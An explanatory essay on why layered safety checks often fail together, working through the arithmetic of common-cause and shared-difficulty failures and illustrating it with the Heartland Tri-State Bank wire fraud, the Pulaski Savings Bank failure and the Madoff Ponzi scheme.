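# Safety layers that fail together because they rely on the same human judgment

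## When several checks protect better than one, and when they do not

Defence in depth, or layered protection, is the practice of putting several safeguards, called checks or layers, between a hazard and the harm it could cause, so that a later one can stop what an earlier one lets through. The idea came from the military, and power stations, hospitals, banks and software companies all use it. A large payment may have to pass a fraud filter, a clerk and a manager, with an auditor checking the books afterwards. A change to a program may go through automatic tests, a colleague's review and a release approval.

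Several checks protect better than one to the extent that they fail independently, which their number alone doesn't show. If every check relies on one person's trust, or on people who all saw the same evidence, a single mistake can get past all of them. Failures of this kind have let through large frauds, a false fingerprint match and a malicious change to widely used software.

*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels of protection for nuclear plants. Careful design and construction should prevent abnormal operation, and control and surveillance systems should detect and correct it if it occurs. Engineered safety features handle the accidents that the designers planned for, accident management handles more severe ones, and an off-site emergency response limits the harm from any radioactive release.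 The group called the independence of the levels "a key element" in keeping a failure at one level from undermining the next. It added that having several levels does not justify running a plant with one of them missing.

In the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), an addendum on small modular reactors, the advisory group held that defence in depth was still valid but that plants needed to make its levels more independent in practice. Small reactors on one site may share a control room or a reactor pool, so one event can more easily affect several of them.

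In the best-known model of layered protection, from the psychologist James Reason, each barrier is a slice of Swiss cheese and the holes are its weaknesses. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that the holes open and close at random, and harm follows when they line up. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who work on assurance for critical systems such as flight control, treat the model in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* as a combination of two strategies, defence in depth and diversity. Diversity means making the safeguards unlike one another. None of the corporate or national AI safety frameworks they had examined by then mentioned either strategy. How often the holes line up has to be calculated separately, because the model does not specify it.

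### Why independent checks multiply

Stacking checks is attractive because several mediocre checks can together do the job of one very good one. Suppose each of three checks misses 10% of bad items, and 1,000 bad items arrive. The first check lets 100 through. If the second and third do as well on the items that reach them as they would on any others, the second lets 10 through and the third lets one through. The combined miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A fourth such check would bring it down to 0.01%.

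That calculation holds only if the checks are independent, meaning that one is no more likely to miss a problem when another has missed it. Dependence can be measured by the second check's conditional miss rate, which is the share of the problems missed by the first check that the second also misses. If the checks are independent, this rate stays at 10%. If it were 50%, the first two checks would let through 50 bad items instead of 10. A manager who tested each check separately would not see the difference, since each would still miss exactly 10%. The dependence shows up only when someone compares the two checks' results on the same items, for instance by planting known bad items in the normal flow of work and recording which checks catch them.

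### A shared cause sets a floor

A common-cause failure is one event or condition that makes several checks fail at once. The IAEA group gave fire, flooding and earthquakes as examples, because each can both start an accident and disable the equipment meant to deal with it. NEI Magazine called the tsunami at Fukushima "an overwhelming common cause failure mechanism". Another IAEA document on defence in depth lists human failure among the common failures that could affect several levels.

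Engineers have a rough formula for this, the beta-factor model, which the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, includes in its handbook for assessing events. Let p be the miss rate of each check, and let β be the share of those misses that come from a cause common to all the checks. The rest of the misses are independent. Then, for n checks,

P(all n fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, each check misses 10% of problems, 1% through the shared cause and 9% independently. Three checks together miss 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.07%. That is more than ten times the 0.1% that independence would give, even though the shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each check's misses. A fourth check lowers the total to about 1.01%, and a hundred more would not bring it below 1%.

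This happens because the number of checks affects only the second term of the formula, which shrinks by a factor of about eleven with every check added. The first term, βp, does not change. At these values, βp is already the larger term with two checks (1% against 0.81%), and with more checks almost all the remaining risk is shared risk. Even if only one miss in a hundred has a common cause (β = 0.01), three checks together miss about 0.2%, twice the figure for independent checks.

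This affects how best to spend a limited budget. Starting from three checks with β = 0.1, halving β cuts the joint miss rate to about 0.59%, which is lower than any number of extra checks of the same kind could achieve. Halving each check's miss rate instead, with β unchanged, cuts the joint rate to about 0.51%.

The model crudely assumes that a shared cause defeats either every check or none. A real cause may defeat two out of three, and the NRC handbook also covers more detailed models for such cases. The value of β is often little better than a guess. Still, the floor does not depend on these details, because any cause that defeats all the checks limits what adding more can achieve.

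### Three ways in which human checks come to depend on each other

The most familiar way human checks become dependent is through inherited judgment, where a checker accepts an earlier person's conclusion instead of reaching one. For example, a finance officer might sign a transfer because the director has already signed it, so the second signature adds no independent judgment. For the bad transfers that the director approved, the officer's conditional miss rate is close to 100%, however good the officer might have been at catching them alone.

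Checkers who reason carefully and never confer can also fail together when they share evidence, meaning that they all decide from the same document, screen or statement. Two clerks who each compare an invoice with the same forged contract will both find that the figures agree. Adding a third clerk or comparing more carefully does not help, because the clerks are already comparing correctly against a false document. To catch the forgery, somebody has to consult a source that the forger did not supply.

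The remaining route is shared difficulty. Separate checkers miss the same problems, such as a well-made forgery or a subtle programming error, because those problems are hard for anyone to spot. This can happen even when the checkers have no contact and do not rely on the same false information. It is the least obvious of the three routes, since an organisation can keep its reviewers in different buildings, give them separate files and still get much less protection than it expects.

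In practice, one stack of checks may contain all three, and each needs a different remedy. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second addresses inherited judgment, but it doesn't help if both reviewers read the same forged document.

### Shared difficulty in numbers

Suppose that 90% of problems are easy and reviewers miss 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and reviewers miss 91% of those. Each reviewer then misses 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10% overall, the same as in the earlier examples. Now let two reviewers work on every case without ever speaking. Both miss an easy problem with probability 0.01², and both miss a hard one with probability 0.91². Over all the problems, the joint miss rate is

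0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.8281 ≈ 0.083

or about 8.3%, where independence would have given 1%. The second reviewer has removed less than a fifth of what the first let through.

Only one problem in ten is hard at the start, but 91% of those the first reviewer misses are hard. The second reviewer therefore gets a much harder set of problems than the first did, and misses about 83% of them. This happens even though the reviewers don't influence each other, because the first check mostly lets through problems that the second is also bad at catching.

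The table compares the three situations. In every column a single check misses 10% of problems.

| Number of checks | Independent | Shared cause (β = 0.1) | Shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% | 3.9% |

With shared difficulty, adding reviewers in this example can bring the miss rate as close to zero as desired, because every reviewer has a 9% chance of catching a hard problem. But it would take 25 reviewers to do as well as two independent ones.

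The general result comes from software engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to get reliable programs by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what to expect if the teams really did work separately. In terms of reviewers, write θ(x) for the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses problem x. For that one problem, two separate reviewers both miss it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the problems gives

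joint miss rate = average of θ² = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across cases

The squared average is what the figure would be if the checks were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty varies between cases, and it can never be negative. In the example, the squared average is 1% and the variance is 7.29%, which add up to the 8.3% found above. Dividing both sides by the average miss rate gives the conditional miss rate, which equals the average miss rate plus the variance divided by the average miss rate. Here that is 10% + 72.9% = 82.9%.

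Eckhardt and Lee proved that the failures are independent only if every possible case is equally difficult. In their example, two similar coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the condition is chosen at random. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, not the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The tosses do not affect each other, but seeing one tail makes it more likely that the condition favours tails, and therefore that the other coin also lands tails.

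Even when the average failure rate is low, assuming that failures are independent can greatly underestimate how often versions of a program fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which 99% of inputs cause no failures in any version, and a randomly chosen version fails on 0.58% of all inputs. Two versions both fail on about 0.37%. Squaring the single-version rate, as independence would imply, gives 0.0034%, which is too low by a factor of about a hundred. The versions tend to fail together because nearly all the failures occur on the same few hard inputs.

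All this assumes that the checkers come from one pool and find the same things hard, which may not be true. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to checks made by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The joint miss rate is then the product of the two average miss rates plus the covariance between the two patterns, which can be negative. Suppose half the problems are accounting errors and half are legal ones. An accountant misses 1% of the accounting errors and 19% of the legal ones, and a lawyer the reverse, so each misses 10% overall. Two such accountants together miss 1.81% of the problems, while an accountant and a lawyer miss only 0.19%. If the two checkers' misses were independent, they would miss 1%.

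Counting on such a result would be unwise. Littlewood and colleagues thought that nobody could yet justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Their more modest conclusion, that some difference in method nearly always helps if the two methods are equally good on average, seems sounder. Without that condition, pairing a method with a very different but much weaker one can be worse than using the better method twice.

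Everything so far also assumes that any one check can stop a bad item. Under a majority vote, adding reviewers can make the panel miss more. If 60% of reviewers would miss a certain problem, a panel of three misses it about 65% of the time and a panel of five about 68%, because a larger panel is more likely to vote the way most reviewers would, which in this case is wrong. Eckhardt and Lee showed that adding programs to a redundant system that uses voting can make it less reliable for the same reason.

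### Why a deceiver does better than chance

The arithmetic above assumes that problems arrive by chance. So does the cheese picture; *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that it draws attention to randomness as opposed to deliberate action. But a fraudster chooses cases deliberately. In the example with easy and hard problems, someone who knows which ones are hard will submit only those, and will get past both reviewers 83% of the time instead of 8.3%. The reviewers are no worse than before, but their average miss rate of 10% applies only to the original mix of easy and hard problems.

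A deceiver can also create the common cause. In an engineering model, β may be roughly stable, because where an earthquake strikes doesn't depend on how much damage it will do there. But a person who learns that four approvers all read one screen, or all defer to one executive, can focus entirely on that screen or executive. If this works, the number of approvers doesn't matter. An estimate of β from ordinary mistakes will therefore be too low for fraud, perhaps much too low, because nobody was looking for the weak point when those mistakes happened.

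Even independent checks need a limit on repeated attempts. Three checks that each miss 10% of bad items together stop 99.9% of them, but an attacker who can try a thousand times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one item past all three.

### What layers still do when they are dependent

A second check can still help. With the beta-factor values above, adding one cuts the miss rate from 10% to 1.81%. In a software study by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that Littlewood and colleagues review, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Yet groups of three that decided by majority were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions. Results varied widely, and some groups of three did worse than some single programs.

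When independent barriers are not feasible, a designer can strengthen a single barrier instead. For example, independent levels of protection may not be feasible against the sudden failure of a reactor's pressure vessel. For such cases, the IAEA group recommended careful choice of materials, periodic inspection and extra safety margins. For the same reason, one demanding check can be better than four weak ones when an opponent is capable enough to beat all four with the same trick.

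Layers can also make an attack harder. A fraudster who has to forge a contract, answer a telephone call about it and keep both stories consistent for a week has more work to do and more chances to make a mistake than one who only has to forge the contract. Many would-be fraudsters will not bother, even if a determined one could manage it.

A check that an attacker will eventually get past can still be useful because of the delay it causes. Studies of severe reactor accidents found that, in most cases, a substantial time passes between the first event and the point at which operators can no longer prevent damage to the core, and plants now plan to use that time. A one-day hold on large transfers similarly gives a bank time to act. But Gregoire, in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, argues that the barriers around a nuclear site are not independent layers, because they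 all serve to detect or delay an intruder and so need a response to go with them. A fence that delays an intruder by ten minutes helps only if guards arrive within that time. Likewise, a hold on a transfer helps only if somebody whom the fraudster has not already persuaded looks at it before the day is over.

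## Heartland Tri-State Bank, where staff approved what the chief executive asked

The chief executive of Heartland Tri-State Bank got ten wire transfers past every check the bank had. The bank was based in Elkhart, Kansas, a town of about 2,000 people. It lent mainly to farmers and had about $139 million in assets. Between 30 May and 7 July 2023, its staff wired $47.1 million of the bank's money to a cryptocurrency account in the chief executive's name, and the state closed the bank on 28 July. The fullest account is the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024). The OIG, or Office of Inspector General, audits how the US central bank supervises other banks.

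The chief executive, Shan Hanes, had fallen for a scam known as pig butchering. A scammer befriends the victim online, shows invented profits on a fake investment, then asks for larger and larger payments to release them. According to *Victim or Perpetrator?* (Engen, 2025), Hanes drained his own accounts, then took money from his daughter's college fund, his church, his investment club and finally the bank. He pleaded guilty to embezzlement, and a judge sentenced him to 293 months in prison.

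The Justice Department's sentencing statement, reprinted in the Federal Reserve OIG's *Former CEO of Failed Bank Sentenced to Prison* (2024), reports 11 wires and the same total. The extra wire is probably a $5,000 transfer in mid-May, which NBC Miami mentions in *Cryptocurrency 'pig butchering' scam wrecks Kansas bank, sends ex-CEO to prison*.

### The checks inside the bank

Until 24 June, the wire system had a built-in limit of $5 million a day for each sender. Seven of the ten wires were sent while that limit applied, and three of those seven exceeded it, by between $1.7 million and $5.3 million. On 24 June, while the fraud was under way, the board cut the limit to $3 million, as McCormick (2024) points out in *A Dominant CEO*. The last three wires all exceeded the new limit, by between $300,000 and $5 million.

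The Federal Reserve OIG found that senior employees had circumvented the limits to process Hanes's requests, and believed that staff who followed the bank's policies would not have sent the wires that ruined it. That is probably true of the wires as Hanes requested them, but a daily limit does not cap the total. At $5 million a day, one sender could have moved the whole $47.1 million in ten working days without exceeding the limit, and could have used up the bank's $13.7 million of capital in three. A daily limit is useful mainly because a request to exceed it gives somebody a reason to ask why. At Heartland, the employees best placed to ask were the ones Hanes had told to send the money.

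Staff had plenty of reasons to question the wire requests. In April 2022 the bank sent 16 wires, and only one was for more than $1 million. The ten wires of 2023 ranged from $1.4 million to $10.3 million, and the requests named a cryptocurrency platform as the recipient, which was odd for a bank that financed farms. Prosecutors said Hanes made many misrepresentations to get the money, but an approver could have noticed that something was wrong without detecting a forged document.

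The policy the board adopted on 24 June also required two-person control, meaning that no employee could complete a wire alone, and an officer's approval for every wire. Examiners had credited the bank with dual controls even before that. Staff followed the two-person rule, but it did not help because the approvers were Hanes's subordinates. Two-person control protects well against a dishonest clerk, who needs a willing accomplice, but a chief executive can instruct the second person to approve. The approval then becomes a case of inherited judgment, and for these wires the second person's conditional miss rate was 100%.

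The employees' reasons for going along are less certain. Regulators told the Federal Reserve OIG that staff may have hesitated to question Hanes, who had worked at the bank and its predecessor for about 30 years, was one of the larger shareholders and held leading positions in the town. One regulator said that when insiders abuse a bank with such a figure at its head, most of the employees involved say they were following orders. The OIG agreed that Hanes's standing and his authority over the approvers had made them reluctant to speak up. However, the OIG interviewed only regulators, so this is an inference rather than the staff's own account.

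The chief financial officer approved wires too. According to Engen, this officer signed off eight of them and sat on the board. The same officer was in charge of compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act, the US law under which banks report suspicious transactions to the authorities. One person was therefore responsible for two checks that would look separate on an organisation chart, and would have had to report as suspicious a payment that he or she had just approved.

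The bank's policy required staff to report insider abuse of any amount. The Federal Reserve OIG found no evidence that, while the wires were going out, anyone had assessed whether to report them. The chief financial officer filed a report on 24 July, 17 days after the last wire and three days after alerting the Federal Reserve to the bank's condition.

Giving the reporting job to someone else would have removed the conflict, but it might not have saved the bank. The rules give a bank 30 days to file a report after it detects suspicious facts about a known person. If someone had suspected the first wire, a report filed on the last permitted day would have arrived on 29 June, after more than $30 million had gone. A report also doesn't stop a payment unless someone with the power to intervene acts on it.

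The June policy added another internal check by making the information technology officer responsible for overseeing compliance and reporting periodically to the board. The board adopted the policy only 13 days before the last wire, too late for the check to matter much.

### The lenders and the examiners

Heartland borrowed nearly all the money it sent. It drew about $24 million on its credit lines at a correspondent bank, which provides payment and other services to smaller banks, and left only about $700,000 unused. It borrowed about $21 million more from a federal home loan bank, one of 11 regional lenders owned by their member banks. It had not borrowed from one in the previous three years. If either lender had refused, the fraud would have been much harder to continue.

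The lenders' checks, however, are meant to get them repaid. The Federal Home Loan Bank System explains in its *Lending and Collateral Q&A* that its banks limit their risk by reviewing a borrower's financial condition and setting collateral and lending policies. A lender with good collateral can be safe even if the borrower wastes the money. Heartland's latest quarterly report, for 31 March, showed a well-capitalised bank with no borrowings. The next was not due until 30 July, and all ten wires were sent between those dates. The Federal Reserve OIG could not establish from the examination records who had requested the loans or what purpose they had given, so it is hard to say how much the lenders should have noticed.

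Bank examiners had visited Heartland four times between 2017 and 2022, and each time gave it an overall rating of 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The Federal Reserve's examiners consistently concluded that its internal controls were adequate, and that management had made them sound by separating duties, using dual controls and having accounts reconciled independently.

In 2019 examiners looked at the wire limits and told the bank to document the board's annual review of them, which it did. The Federal Reserve OIG thought this episode had no bearing on the failure, because the problem in 2023 was that staff broke the limits. The examiners had, however, established that the limits existed and that the directors had reviewed them. If the chief executive had never asked an employee to break a limit, ordinary records could not have shown whether the employee would refuse.

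### The "dominant official" label

In their 2017 and 2022 reports, the examiners described Hanes as a "dominant official". The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) also uses the term in its examination manual, for someone with material influence over virtually all decisions about a bank's policies and operations, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *In-Depth Review of Pulaski Savings Bank* (2026).

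Federal Reserve staff said Hanes was labeled dominant because he was closely involved in the bank's daily operations. They said the label was not necessarily a cause for concern, since small banks often have such a person. This is reasonable up to a point. A bank in a town of 2,000 people may have only one person able to run it, and if examiners treated every such bank as a problem, they would learn very little from the label.

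The FDIC's manual similarly considers a dominant official a supervisory concern when there is another risk factor, such as weak internal controls or inadequate board oversight. This treats the controls and the official's dominance as separate, so examiners at Heartland could find the controls adequate and conclude that Hanes's dominance was tolerable. But two-person control was adequate only as long as the second person was willing to refuse. Hanes's dominance weakened that control by making it harder for employees to refuse him, the person they would most need to refuse.

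The Federal Reserve OIG accepted that Hanes's position, though it contributed to the failure, may not have been a cause for concern at the time. It also held that the examiners had no reason to think such a fraud likely at a bank with satisfactory ratings.

### How the wires came to light

On 5 July Hanes asked Brian Mitchell, a farmer and cinema owner who banked at Heartland, to lend him $12 million for ten days, and offered him $1 million in return. He showed Mitchell an account on his phone that seemed to hold more than $40 million in cryptocurrency and said he needed the loan to release it. Mitchell, a former accountant, told him it was a scam and refused. Hanes assured him that none of the money was the bank's. Later that day, bank employees wired $8 million to the scammers on Hanes's instructions, and two days later they wired another $4.4 million.

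The following week, a worried employee told Mitchell that Hanes had wired money out of the bank, according to an interview Mitchell gave CNBC that NBC Miami republished. Mitchell told a director that night. The employee's warning thus reached the board through a customer, an improvised version of the reporting channels that let staff bypass a superior.

Mitchell had advantages over the staff. He did not work for Hanes, who was asking for Mitchell's own money on absurdly generous terms. Mitchell also heard the cryptocurrency story in full, which the employees may not have. Still, somebody outside the chain of command recognised what was happening in one conversation.

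### Would approval by the board have stopped the wires?

A senior bank regulator told the Federal Reserve OIG that Heartland should have had tiered approval, with the level of approval depending on the size of the wire and who requested it. A large request from an officer would go to the board. Another regulator wanted every exception to the wire policy to go to the board. The OIG agreed that a tiered policy might have given the directors a chance to detect the activity and perhaps prevent the failure. It found no specific guidance on tiered approval in the two main manuals it consulted, so Heartland had not ignored an established standard.

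The idea has much in its favor. Six of the nine directors came from outside the bank and did not work for Hanes. The burden on the board would have been small. A threshold of $1 million would have caught all ten wires, yet it would have sent the board only one in April 2022. In July, Hanes finally asked the directors for money. He admitted that he had put bank funds into cryptocurrency and asked them to borrow $18 million more, promising a $20 million profit. Engen reports that they refused unanimously.

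But that refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then the directors had Mitchell's warning and Hanes's own admission. Their earlier reactions are a better guide. Jim Tucker, a director, told Engen that he first heard of an unusually large wire in early July, along with a plausible story about Hanes helping a young borrower, and did not suspect a crime. When a second large wire came up, Hanes called it a mistake, and Tucker says questions then began to arise. Tucker asked, "how do you run a bank and not trust your president?" His father, the chairman, greatly admired Hanes.

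Hanes may have lied to the board about more than the wires. In *A bank failure shattered trust in this Kansas town*, McCoy reports an allegation that he told the directors the bank had $100 million in liability insurance, when the real figure appeared to be $2 million. Directors do not take orders from the chief executive, but if they get their information from him, they can end up with the same false beliefs as his staff.

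The board would probably have approved the first wire, for $1.5 million, if Hanes had told a convincing story. He would have had much more trouble getting the same directors to approve the $10 million wire of 14 June, which was almost three-quarters of the bank's capital and followed several other large payments to a cryptocurrency platform. If they had refused that wire and everything after it, the loss would have been about $11 million at most. That would have been terrible for a bank with $13.7 million in capital, but the bank might have survived.

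All this depends on the request reaching the board. Employees who broke a limit in the wire system because Hanes asked them to could have skipped a call to the directors for the same reason. Tiered approval would have been much stronger if the correspondent bank that processed Heartland's wires had held any large one until an outside director confirmed it. Brendan Clegg, a banking lawyer quoted by Engen, would also refer unusually high borrowing to the board. That would have given Heartland's directors another chance to notice, since the loans paid for nearly everything.

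### Pulaski Savings Bank, where examiners did not use the label

Pulaski Savings Bank in Chicago, another small bank, failed in January 2025 after examiners had worried for years about how much its chief executive did. It had one office and about $46 million in assets. At least $20.7 million of its customers' certificates of deposit, which are fixed-term savings accounts, were missing from its main computer system, and recording them wiped out the bank's capital. The FDIC expected to lose about $28.4 million, or 62% of the bank's assets, compared with an average of 17% for other failures over five years, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Failed Bank Review* (2025).

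The inspector general did not attribute the missing records to fraud or identify who was responsible for them in either of its two reviews. Pulaski resembled Heartland in how many checks depended on one person. Its chief executive was also its chief financial officer and chief credit officer. The same person prepared the financial statements, the reports to regulators, many of the board's reports and the board's minutes, and was responsible for making sure the bank addressed internal audit's concerns. A director who checked the accounts against those board reports would have been comparing two documents prepared by the same person.

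In 2022 the examiners rated the risk of relying on a few key people as high, and in 2023 they wrote that the chief executive's duties "appear[ed] to be excessive for any one individual". They lowered the rating for management and renewed an agreement under which the bank was supposed to improve its board oversight and plan for succession. But they did not believe the chief executive had material influence over the bank's operations, so they did not label the chief executive a dominant official. FDIC staff later told the agency's Office of Inspector General that the label would have been appropriate in hindsight but would not have changed what they did.

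That is plausible, and it suggests that the label has little effect. The FDIC's manual requires examiners who apply the label to describe the official's influence and the board's independence, raise any concerns with the board and consider the effect on the bank's ratings. Examiners at Pulaski did much of this without using the label. The inspector general still urged them to apply it consistently, and had criticised FDIC examiners in 2020 for being slow to identify a dominant president at Enloe State Bank in Texas. The FDIC had revised its manual after that case.

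A larger problem may have been that the examiners were thinking mainly about the danger of losing the chief executive. The manual describes key person risk mainly as the danger of losing someone the bank cannot do without, and it suggests protections such as life insurance, succession planning and cross-training. That danger was plain during the 2023 examination, when the chief executive was away ill and the bank could not produce many of the documents that examiners wanted. But a succession plan does little to check the work of a key person who is still there.

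An outside contractor the bank had hired to update its general ledger discovered that some certificates of deposit were not in the main system. Examiners confirmed this in December 2024.

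## Bernard Madoff, whose checkers each relied on someone else's check

Unlike Heartland's approvers, who worked for the man they would have had to refuse, most of the people who could have checked on Bernard Madoff did not work for him. They included investors and their advisers, the managers of large funds, those funds' auditors and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms. Madoff still defrauded his clients for about two decades, until he ran short of money and confessed.

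Madoff owned a well-known stockbroking firm in New York and had chaired the board of the NASDAQ stock market. He also managed money for clients, telling them he invested it in the shares of large US companies and used options to limit the gains and losses. He reported good and remarkably steady returns. He was running a Ponzi scheme, paying investors with other investors' money, and he invented the trades on their statements. In December 2008 clients asked for billions of dollars back and he could not pay. Prosecutors said he had cost investors at least $13 billion and possibly as much as $65 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff’s lies weren’t scrutinized*. A judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison.

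In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, Kotz (2009), the SEC's inspector general, gave a Senate committee the findings of his eight-month investigation. Between June 1992 and December 2008, the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff, and it knew of two sceptical press articles from 2001. It conducted three examinations and two investigations related to his investment business, but its staff never verified his trading with an independent third party.

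### What each layer checked

Investment funds often keep their assets with a separate custodian, usually a bank, which can confirm that the assets exist. Madoff instead told customers that his own firm held their securities. He chose the trades, claimed to carry them out and hold the shares, and issued the statements. An investor or adviser who matched a statement against the trade confirmations would learn only whether the firm's records agreed with each other.

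Many investors reached Madoff through feeder funds, which collected money and passed it to him for a fee. One sceptical investor estimated that the managers of Fairfield Sentry, a $4 billion feeder fund, made $100 million a year "for doing absolutely nothing", in a message that Eschwie (2004) passed on to colleagues at the SEC (*E-mails obtained during IA examination*). A client might reasonably have assumed that managers who earned so much had checked where the money went.

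The feeder funds had Madoff's statements and confirmations but could not easily verify them. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) notes that only regulators and the market's own record-keepers could see the trade data that would have contradicted him. The funds, their advisers and their auditors could not see it without special legal authority. The funds could still have insisted on a separate custodian or taken their money elsewhere.

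The funds' auditors had to establish that each fund's assets existed, and a feeder fund's main asset was its account with Madoff. Some of them turned to Madoff's own auditor, David Friehling. The SEC's *Complaint* against Friehling alleges that several customers, or their auditors, hired him to check their accounts, including whether the securities in them were real. He assured them in writing that he had done so, but according to the SEC, he had not.

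Friehling was the only certified accountant at a small practice in New City, New York. Madoff's firm paid the practice $186,000 a year for audit, bookkeeping and tax work, and Friehling and his family had accounts with Madoff nominally worth more than $14 million. His most important task was to confirm that the securities held for customers existed. The SEC alleges that he counted the paper certificates in the office and never asked the depository about the rest. He also signed a report on the firm's internal controls that Madoff's managers had written for him.

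Auditors often write to a firm's customers to ask whether they agree with their account statements. Madoff's firm sent out such letters in Friehling's name, but they could reveal almost nothing because the firm chose which customers to ask, Friehling did not compare the replies with the firm's books, and the customers had only Madoff's figures to go by. The letters still gave customers the impression that an independent auditor was checking the firm.

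Friehling's work was also supposed to be checked. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants arranges for experienced auditors to review the work of firms that audit private companies. CNNMoney (2008) reported that Friehling's firm had not been reviewed since 1993, because every year it told the institute in writing that it did no audits, and the institute accepted this.

Unlike most of the others, Friehling was allegedly dishonest. The SEC later proposed a partial judgment that would stop him from disputing the allegations when a court set the financial penalties.

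The SEC could get the outside records that investors could not. Its first opportunity came in 1992, when its staff suspected that an investment company offering "100%" safe investments was a Ponzi scheme. They learned that the company had placed all its customers' money with Madoff, and they made sure the customers got it back. Kotz found that the staff seemed not to have considered whether Madoff was repaying these customers with other clients' money. Repayment was poor evidence of honesty, since a Ponzi scheme can repay customers as long as enough new money keeps arriving.

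Two more examinations followed in 2004 and 2005, one from Washington and one from New York. Both concentrated on front-running, in which a broker trades just ahead of customers' orders to profit from the price change they cause. In looking for front-running, the examiners were assuming that Madoff's profits were real, even if he made them illegally. The New York team ruled out front-running, still could not explain his returns, and closed the examination anyway.

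The second investigation, in 2006, followed a complaint that called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". Staff spent most of it on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether the funds that invested with him had disclosed enough to their own investors. When he gave evasive or contradictory answers, they accepted his explanations.

### Confirmation by an outside record-keeper

The Depository Trust Company (DTC) keeps records of the shares that US brokers hold. Madoff led his customers to believe that their shares were held there in his firm's name. DTC could have confirmed this if it were true.

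In 2009, consultants working for the inspector general compared DTC's records with the trade confirmations that Madoff's firm had issued to one client, Fairfield Sentry. The confirmations showed Fairfield Sentry holding 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies on 26 January 2005, almost 400 times the 90,200 shares of those companies that DTC's records showed for Madoff's entire firm that day. The consultants thought most of those 90,200 shares probably belonged to the firm's ordinary trading business.

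The consultants also compared trading volumes. According to Madoff's statements, two funds run by the manager Kingate traded 1,643,600 shares of the software company Oracle on 14 March 2005. Madoff's firm had reported only about 136,850 Oracle shares to the market for all its business that day. For every stock on every day the consultants examined, the volume on the statements was two to 12 times the reported volume. An examiner could have made either comparison without understanding options or having a theory of how Madoff earned his returns.

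SEC staff came close to an outside check at least six times, as Kotz and the inspector general's reports describe.

| Inquiry | Outside source | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | DTC | Examiners got DTC's records from Madoff instead of from DTC |
| 2004 examination | The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which regulated brokers | Staff drafted a request for trade data but never sent it, saying the data would take too long to review |
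| 2005 examination | Barclays, through which Madoff said trades were cleared | The bank reported no recent transactions in his account, and nobody followed up |
| 2006 investigation | NASD | It reported that he held no options on the date in question, and nobody followed up |
| 2006 investigation | European firms on the other side of his supposed trades | Staff drafted a letter but decided not to send it |
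| 2006 investigation | DTC | Madoff gave staff his account number, and nobody contacted DTC |

Madoff expected to be caught when SEC staff asked for his DTC account number. He told the inspector general he thought "it was the end game, over", according to interview extracts in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*. He was astonished that the staff didn't call DTC.

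The Barclays reply shows that an outside check can be made and still be wasted. The SEC official who received the reply assumed that Madoff must have traded through a foreign broker, and the examiners did not recall seeing it. Barclays had also said that a British affiliate did business with a Madoff company, but nobody contacted the affiliate.

A single request would not always have settled the matter. On some days Fairfield's entire portfolio was supposedly in US Treasury bills, which foreign institutions can also hold, so an examiner who asked about one of those days might not have got a definite total. Madoff also said he traded in Europe before the US markets opened. The consultants considered the European market in US shares far too thin for trades of the size he claimed, but someone would have had to know that or ask about it.

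His clients' documents could also have helped the examiners. Madoff told the New York examiners that he had stopped using options after January 2004, yet trade confirmations he issued to Fairfield in 2005 showed options trades. The examiners wanted to visit the feeder funds, but their supervisor told them not to, apparently partly for fear of a lawsuit if the funds then withdrew their money. So Madoff could tell the SEC one thing and his clients another with little risk that they would compare what he had told them.

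### How a failed check weakened the others

Kotz found that investors who were unsure about Madoff felt reassured because the SEC had examined him and found no fraud. Madoff encouraged this by mentioning the examinations when potential investors hesitated. Investors could not easily know that the examiners had been looking for front-running and had never established whether Madoff had made any trades.

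This happened even at Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund firm with great expertise in trading, which had money with Madoff through another fund. By 2003 its staff had serious doubts about him. The finance professor Varma writes in *Madoff and Renaissance Technologies* that some of them wanted to get out completely, while others were reassured that he had survived an SEC investigation. The firm halved its stake.

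A weak check can therefore be worse than none. Suppose investors miss 20% of frauds when they do their own research, but half of them skip the research if a regulator has found nothing wrong. They then miss 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 20% = 60% of the frauds the regulator missed. If the regulator catches half of all frauds, 30% get past both checks, compared with 20% if there were no regulator. The regulator would have to catch more than two-thirds of frauds to make investors safer than they would be without it.

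Those figures are only an illustration, and they apply only if the two checks are otherwise independent. They don't depend on anyone being lazy. Skipping expensive research is sensible if a competent regulator has already done it, although people may also make less effort simply because they know others are checking.

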